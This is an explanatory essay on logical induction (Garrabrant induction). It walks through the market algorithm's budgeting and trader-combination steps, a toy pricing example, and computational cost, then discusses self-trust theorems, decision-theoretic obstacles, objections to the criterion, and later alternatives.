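1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (*b* + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))).

If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, the factor scaling its order is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the factor is the smallest ratio of the trader's remaining money to its loss across the plausible worlds.

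Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has bought two shares of sentence A at 30 cents each. It now orders four shares of an unrelated sentence B at 25 cents each. If neither sentence has been settled, both are false in some plausible world. In that world the trader has 40 cents left and the new order would lose $1, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4 and the trader gets 1.6 shares. If the deductive process has already output A, the first two shares are worth $2 in every plausible world. The trader then has $2.40, so it receives its full order.

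If the trader's original orders would have lost the whole budget of *b* dollars in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on, even if the deductive process later rules out that world. A trader that never loses that much trades exactly as it would without a budget. Since a trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, a copy of it with a budget above that limit exploits the market too.

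The algorithm uses the deductive process only in Budgeter. MarketMaker checks a trade in every possible world, including those the deductive process has ruled out. A new theorem therefore affects prices only by changing how much each trader can bet.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of the efficient traders. To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each pair defines a trader. On day *n*, the program runs for the number of steps that the polynomial gives for *n*. If it outputs a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses that strategy. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

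Trader *k* joins the firm on day *k*, in one copy for each budget *b* = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The firm's strategy is the sum of all these copies' orders, with a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*) for each:

TradingFirmₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−*k*−*b*) · Budgeterₙ(*b*, trader *k*).

This sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can compute it. Only *n* traders have joined by day *n*. Copies of a trader whose budgets exceed the most it could have lost so far all place the same orders, so their weights can be added together. Xu's simpler version gives his $1 traders weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

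A copy with budget *b* never loses more than *b* dollars, and the weighted losses of all copies total at most $2. Suppose trader 3 exploits the market and never loses as much as $4. The firm holds its $4 copy with weight 2^(−7), or 1/128. Once that copy is ahead by $128,256 in some plausible world, the firm is ahead by at least $1,000 there, even if every other copy has lost its whole budget. Since the copy's possible winnings have no upper limit, neither do the firm's. (Joining on day 3 instead of day 1 changes the trader's net worth by only a limited amount.) The same calculation works for any trader and any budget, so if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

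### The full algorithm and a toy market

On day *n*, TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to work out its strategy, and MarketMaker then finds prices for that strategy. If Pₙ stands for the prices on day *n*, then

Pₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁), P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁).

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which also uses the name "Garrabrant induction", presents the algorithm as this kind of mutual recursion. The firm's strategy is a formula into which MarketMaker can substitute candidate prices for the current day, so the recursion is not viciously circular.

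These prices meet the criterion because no efficient trader exploits them. If one did, the firm would too, which is impossible because MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1 in every world. The firm is far too slow to count as efficient, but MarketMaker works against any trader whose strategy it can compute.

A toy market with one sentence shows how prices form. Trader A has weight 1/2 and orders 0.8 − *p* shares, while trader B has weight 1/4 and orders 0.2 − *p*. Their combined order is

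½(0.8 − *p*) + ¼(0.2 − *p*) = 0.45 − 0.75*p*,

which is zero at a price of 60 cents. At that price, A buys a tenth of a share and B sells a tenth, after weighting. If the sentence is true, A gains 4 cents and B loses 4. If it is false, A loses 6 cents and B gains 6. MarketMaker prevents the firm as a whole from gaining, but individual traders inside it still win and lose.

If trader C joins with weight 1/8 and buys four shares at any price, the combined order becomes 0.95 − 0.75*p*, which is positive even at $1, so the price goes to $1. (If C bought only one share, the price would rise to about 77 cents.) If C has a budget of $10 and the sentence remains unsettled, C spends $4 on each of the first two days. On the third day it can spend only $2, and the price falls to about 95 cents. From the fourth day Budgeter excludes C, and the price returns to 60 cents. But if the deductive process outputs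 the sentence on the second day, C has lost nothing in any plausible world, so it can go on buying and the price stays at $1.

### Speed

The paper gives no running time for the algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The running time is certainly enormous, though. Even if MarketMaker considered only whole-cent prices, ten sentences would have about 10^20 possible price lists, and the subroutine might have to test each list against 1,024 combinations of true and false.

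The weights cause a different kind of delay. If a useful trader were fiftieth on the list, it would join on day 50, and its $1 copy would have a weight of less than one part in 10^15, so it would have to win a lot before it had much effect on prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but they leave its size as an open problem.

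Forecasting one event at a time is much easier. Vovk and colleagues find the price by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1, and ten halvings locate it to about a tenth of a cent. They tested a simplified version of their method on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which follows the proportion of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly, then rose but lingered around 0.5. Setting prices against a gambler is therefore practical on a small scale. Garrabrant induction takes so much computation because it applies this idea to many linked sentences and to every efficient trader.

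### Solomonoff induction and defensive forecasting

Xu compares the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which predicts observations by combining the forecasts of all possible programs, giving more weight to simple programs and to those that have predicted well. Each program has to model the whole world, from the motion of the moon to the fall of an apple in Xu's example, but a trader can specialise in one kind of sentence. The double-negation trader corrects an inconsistency without using the sentence's meaning or estimating whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this specialisation one of the main reasons their method works, since many narrow corrections can add up to a model that no single trader has.

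Two details of Xu's comparison are only roughly right. In general, Garrabrant induction sets prices at which the traders' orders balance. Xu writes that it predicts a weighted average of its experts' predictions, which is true for traders A and B, whose preferred prices of 80 and 20 cents average to 60 when A counts double. But the double-negation trader has no prediction to average. Budgeter also excludes only the copies of a trader that have used up their budgets, while copies with larger budgets and smaller weights continue to trade. Xu simplifies this to the algorithm discarding traders that lose too much.

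A commenter on the guide also objected to Xu's choice of name. Xu explains that Solomonoff described an uncomputable algorithm and Garrabrant a computable one. The commenter called this misleading, because one can make Solomonoff's method computable by limiting the running time of its programs, or make Garrabrant's uncomputable by removing the limit on its traders. Another reader asked whether removing that limit would make the theory trivial, since a trader that knew every answer would immediately push all prices to their final values. The first commenter replied that removing the time limit still doesn't admit uncomputable traders, and that even a trader who knew everything would move prices only gradually, since the criterion allows limited profits. The objection is mathematically correct, but the more important difference is that Solomonoff's programs make forecasts, while Garrabrant's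 traders bet against the forecasts of the whole system.

The same commenter thought the guide should have mentioned Vovk and colleagues' method of defensive forecasting as a precursor. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the method to a lemma by Leonid Levin on tests of randomness and a 2004 result by Takemura. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends it to many dimensions and proves that the forecaster can always find a point where the gambler's bet cannot gain, whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues prove essentially the same result for MarketMaker. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) still describes these techniques as "underappreciated".

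MarketMaker has a clear predecessor in defensive forecasting, where the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. But a mathematical sentence may remain unsettled for an extremely long time, or forever, which leaves a trader's capital uncertain in the meantime. Budgeter handles this by checking the trader's capital in every plausible world, a step that defensive forecasting doesn't need.

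### Whether every logical inductor is a market of traders

The algorithm is one way to produce a logical inductor, and others may work quite differently. In 2019, John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that the prices of *any* logical inductor are also the prices of some market that contains all the efficient traders. His argument adds a trader that always takes the opposite side of the others' combined order, so all orders cancel out at the given prices.

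The extra trader also needs a limited budget, since otherwise this trick would seem to work for any prices, even exploitable ones. The extra trader's worst possible loss equals the other traders' best possible gain. If they could exploit the prices, their gains would have no limit, and the extra trader would eventually go bankrupt. Wentworth argues that if no efficient trader can exploit the prices and the traders' budgets have a finite total, their combined gains are limited, so a large enough budget keeps the extra trader from ever going bankrupt. For the prices that the paper's own algorithm produces, $1 is enough, because the firm never gains that much.

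The result describes all possible logical inductors, since they can differ only in the traders' budgets and the extra trader's behaviour. It does not help anyone build a faster one, because Wentworth works out the extra trader's orders from prices he already has, and some other method must find those prices first.

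## Why does logical induction matter for theories of agents, and where does it fall short?

Agent foundations is research on what it means for an idealised agent to reason and decide well, including when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent may need to predict what its own program will do, what it will believe next month, or how another program will respond to it. Even if it can read all the relevant source code, it may not have time to work out the answers, so it faces logical uncertainty.

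In one case of this kind, an agent can do surprisingly well with proof alone. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. Peano arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. It therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate.

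Levine suggests that an agent that finds no proof of whether its opponent will cooperate could use a logical inductor's price for "my opponent cooperates" as its current estimate. Levine gives no theorem about how such agents would play.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

Löb's theorem also limits what an agent that relies on proof can believe about itself. Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for any φ that it doesn't prove. When φ is "0 = 1", this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. So an agent that believes only what it has proved cannot conclude that everything it proves tomorrow will be true, even though it will use the same axioms. It then has no good reason to leave a decision to its later self.

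Logical inductors do trust their later beliefs, in a probabilistic sense. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in two theorems that Xu's guide omits. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day *n*, let Eₙ be an expected value calculated from that day's prices, and let *f*(*n*) be a later day given by a simple enough rule. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_*f*(*n*)(φₙ)),

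where the difference between the two sides vanishes as *n* grows. The paper calls this "no expected net update". If the inductor thinks its later price is equally likely to be 80 cents or 30 cents, its price now should be about 55. If the price were 45 cents, a trader could buy a share and sell, for 55 cents, a bundle of bets that pays whatever the share costs on the later day. On that day the trader would sell the share, use the money to pay off the bundle, and keep 10 cents.

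This theorem constrains only the average. A reasoner might expect its later price to be 90 or 10 cents with equal probability, price the sentence at 50 cents now, and also believe that the sentence will be true exactly when the later price is 10. The average is right, but the reasoner thinks its later self will always be wrong. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

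A logical inductor may currently assign φ a low probability, but conditional on its later assigning φ more than 95 per cent, it now assigns φ at least about 95 per cent.

In the exact theorem, the condition "above *p*" takes effect gradually as the later price rises past *p*. This is because some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "my price on day *f*(*n*) will be below 50 cents". If that price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so trusting the price would be a mistake. A logical inductor gives the sentence a probability near zero conditional on the price being exactly 50 cents, but about one half conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents.

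Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already replace logically omniscient reasoners in models in game theory and economics. This is plausible when a model uses only an agent's beliefs. But most of the difficulties involve decisions, and the self-trust theorem doesn't cover whether the agent's later decisions will be good.

### Choosing what to think about

Garrabrant induction can't focus on a single question, as a person can when they think about tomorrow's weather in New York and ignore other questions. It sets prices for every sentence its traders buy and sell, whichever one the user cares about, so the user has to run the whole market for longer to get a more accurate price for one sentence.

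In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not provide this. Xu suggests that a larger reasoner could use a logical inductor as one of its tools and decide when it was worth running, though he calls this speculative. The larger reasoner would still face the same problem, because it would need its own way of making decisions under logical uncertainty.

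### Actions the agent will not take

To choose between actions, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each one. But if the agent is a deterministic program, its code already settles which action it will take, so supposing that it takes any other action means supposing something logically impossible. Such a supposition is called a counterpossibility.

Mathematicians reason comfortably about counterpossibilities. If asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician might answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, because a counterexample to the theorem would yield such a curve. Classical logic gives no reason to prefer this answer, since everything follows from a contradiction. Probability theory doesn't help either, because the probability of B given A is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A, and a logical inductor's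 price for "Fermat's last theorem is false" tends to zero. The paper shows that one can safely condition a logical inductor on sentences consistent with the axioms, but no counterpossibility is consistent with them.

A reader of the guide pointed out that the price of "the theorem is false" may be above zero on every actual day, so one could condition on it at any finite time and perhaps take the limit of the results. Another commenter replied that they would be surprised if this worked, but didn't say why. One reason for doubt is that a conditional probability is a ratio of two prices, which is unreliable when both are very small. If "the theorem is false" costs a thousandth of a cent, and "the theorem is false and some elliptic curve is not modular" costs half as much, the conditional probability is 50 per cent. Changing the second price by half a thousandth of a cent could make it 0 or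 100 per cent. The criterion makes pricing errors vanish eventually, but here the prices vanish too, so nothing guarantees that their ratio settles on a sensible value.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can make an agent get even a trivial decision wrong. Each day, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected payoff given each action, and takes the $5 only if the expected payoff given that action is higher. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever.

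This can happen if one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. The trader uses conditional contracts, which refund the stake if their condition turns out false. It bets that the agent will get $5 if the agent takes the $5, and nothing if the agent takes the $10. The agent relies on these prices and takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the stake on the second is refunded, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. One reader asked whether extra traders could fix this by betting that each action has at least a small probability. The reply was that the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

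Garrabrant considers forcing the agent to explore by having it take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. The agent then learns to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. But an agent that makes many decisions could do something disastrous while exploring. The agent also learns the wrong lesson from exploration when someone is predicting its behaviour. Suppose that, besides the $5 or $10, the agent receives $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets about $105, and one that reliably takes the $10 gets about $10. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so on those days the prediction is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 and misses the large reward. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a Prisoner's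 Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it.

Commenters on Garrabrant's post noted that proof-based agents can make the simple choice between $5 and $10 without exploring, and that a logical inductor could too if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved. This doesn't help an agent that can't prove the consequences of its actions and has to generalise from experience, which is the situation logical induction was meant for.

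### When knowing more leads to worse choices

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor knows exactly when the agent will explore. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, which a powerful predictor does not see, and again takes $5 or $10. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives up to $100, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 after tails.

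The best policy is to take the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails, which earns $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. But an agent that has seen tails gains nothing by taking the $5, and an agent that has seen heads can no longer affect what it would have done after tails. An agent guided by a logical inductor therefore learns to take the $10 in both cases, for an average of about $10. Before the toss, it would want to commit to the better policy, so by its own standards it should change how it makes decisions. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player who always makes the best play for the cards in hand reveals those cards.

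A Bayesian agent can solve the problem with updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. A logical inductor has no equivalent set of initial probabilities to use. Its later beliefs don't come from updating its early ones on new evidence, and those early beliefs may be bad. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how to combine updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty.

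### Universal claims

Logical induction also cannot always become certain of a universal claim by verifying the claim's instances, and neither can any other computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should do this.

To see why, suppose a method could. In the limit, it would be certain of every true universal claim. It would also be certain of every true claim of the form "there is an *x* for which something holds for all *y*", because once a suitable *x* is fixed, the rest is a true universal claim. For any two claims of this form that exclude each other, the method's probability for the first would always have to converge, to 1 if the first is true and to 0 if the second is. No program can do this for all such pairs, even if it may revise its answers forever. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski that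 requires only a very weak form of coherence, but assumes that the method is non-dogmatic.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic, for example, is the universal claim that no proof, however long, ends in a contradiction. Assuming this is true, a logical inductor's price on day *n* for "no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches $1, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. But the axioms do not settle the full claim, so its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. Similarly, if a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove it, the price on day *n* for "this program halts within *f*(*n*) steps" approaches $0, but the price for "this program never halts" does not approach $1. An agent with limited time usually needs only the bounded claims, so this limitation matters much less to it than logical induction's lack of a way to make decisions.

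### Objections to the criterion

One objection is that the criterion is too strong, because a logical inductor's own limiting beliefs fail it. Diffractor's post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* makes this argument for any market whose prices never change.

Some sentences describe the beginning of an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and the axioms leave open which of them are true. Exactly one of the 1,024 possible ten-digit beginnings is right. Their prices add up to $1, so at least one costs about a tenth of a cent or less. A trader goes through the beginnings of every length, spending $1 on one sentence each day and selling its shares the next day at the same price. It never has more than $1 at risk. But when it buys that cheap ten-digit sentence, it gets at least 1,024 shares and is at least $1,023 ahead in some plausible world. Some longer beginnings are even cheaper,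 so its possible winnings have no limit, and it exploits the market.

The trader never keeps these winnings because it sells its shares the next day, and the post suggests weakening the definition of exploitation. One option is to require that the trader's net worth in some world grows without limit and stays high. A reply to the post argued that constant prices would still be exploitable. A trader could buy longer and longer conjunctions, spending 50 cents on one that costs at most 50 cents a share, 25 cents on one that costs at most 25, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total, and if all the sentences were true, it would own an ever-growing number of winning shares. The post's other option is to count only winnings that occur in a set of worlds with positive probability.

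A reader of Xu's guide called Diffractor's result "pretty troubling". Another commenter found it "puzzling but far from damning" and described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. According to this commenter, who credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof, any method that meets the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process also meets the original one. The weaker criterion would then add only methods tailored to particular deductive processes, which can have the answers built in. If this is right, the objection concerns how best to define exploitation and doesn't affect which general algorithms qualify. But the commenter was citing the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further assumptions. In August 2026, a LessWrong commenter still gave Diffractor's result as a reason for having abandoned logical induction.

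Others consider the criterion too weak. One contributor to *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* imagined changing the algorithm so that it stopped adding traders after some enormous number. It would no longer produce a logical inductor, but its prices would match the original's for longer than a human lifetime. The contributor concluded that meeting the criterion can't be what makes the prices good in practice. The reply was that each guarantee depends on particular traders. For a given list of theorems and margin of error, one trader is enough, and the guarantee still holds if that trader joins before the cut-off. Both sides agreed that the order of the traders matters a great deal, and the criterion doesn't specify that order.

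In November 2025, Abram Demski raised a different objection on LessWrong. Logical inductors come to obey the laws of probability approximately, but Demski argues that this isn't evidence for those laws, because the framework assumes classical logic from the start. In every plausible world, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so one share of each is worth $1 in total. An earlier draft of the theory made this an explicit rule, which let anyone who owned a fifth of a share of each exchange them for 20 cents. If a share of the sentence costs 50 cents and a share of its negation costs 45, a trader can buy a fifth of each for 19 cents and make a profit of one cent, so the rule leads directly to prices that add up to $1.

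Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1. Demski's point is correct, but it applies equally to ordinary Dutch book arguments, which also assume that exactly one of "heads" and "not heads" pays out. Demski's point weakens the case for coherence more than the case for timely learning, since the definition of a plausible world does not include the patterns that a logical inductor learns before they are proved.

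### Later alternatives

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Each day, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. In place of traders, there are efficiently computable hypotheses that recommend an option and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of what it promised. In the choice between $5 and $10, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 passes every test, so the agent can't keep choosing the $5.

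Xu later worked on an approach that relies on explicit arguments instead of competing traders. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks for a procedure that treats quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related, and then revises its estimate. For example, a number N near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, so treating N and N + 2 as independent gives about a 1 in 53,000 chance that both are prime. But if N is an odd prime, N + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. A logical inductor would have to learn this correction from traders that profit from it, whereas the proposed procedure should be able to get it directly from the argument. The paper presents finding a fully general procedure as an open problem.

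The 2024 paper *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* replaces the shares traded in Garrabrant induction's market with options. No finite calculation can directly settle the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, so a share in it may never pay out. Options turn a bet on the claim into a game. The player betting against the claim names a number, the player betting on it names a larger pair, and a calculation shows whether both numbers in the pair are prime.
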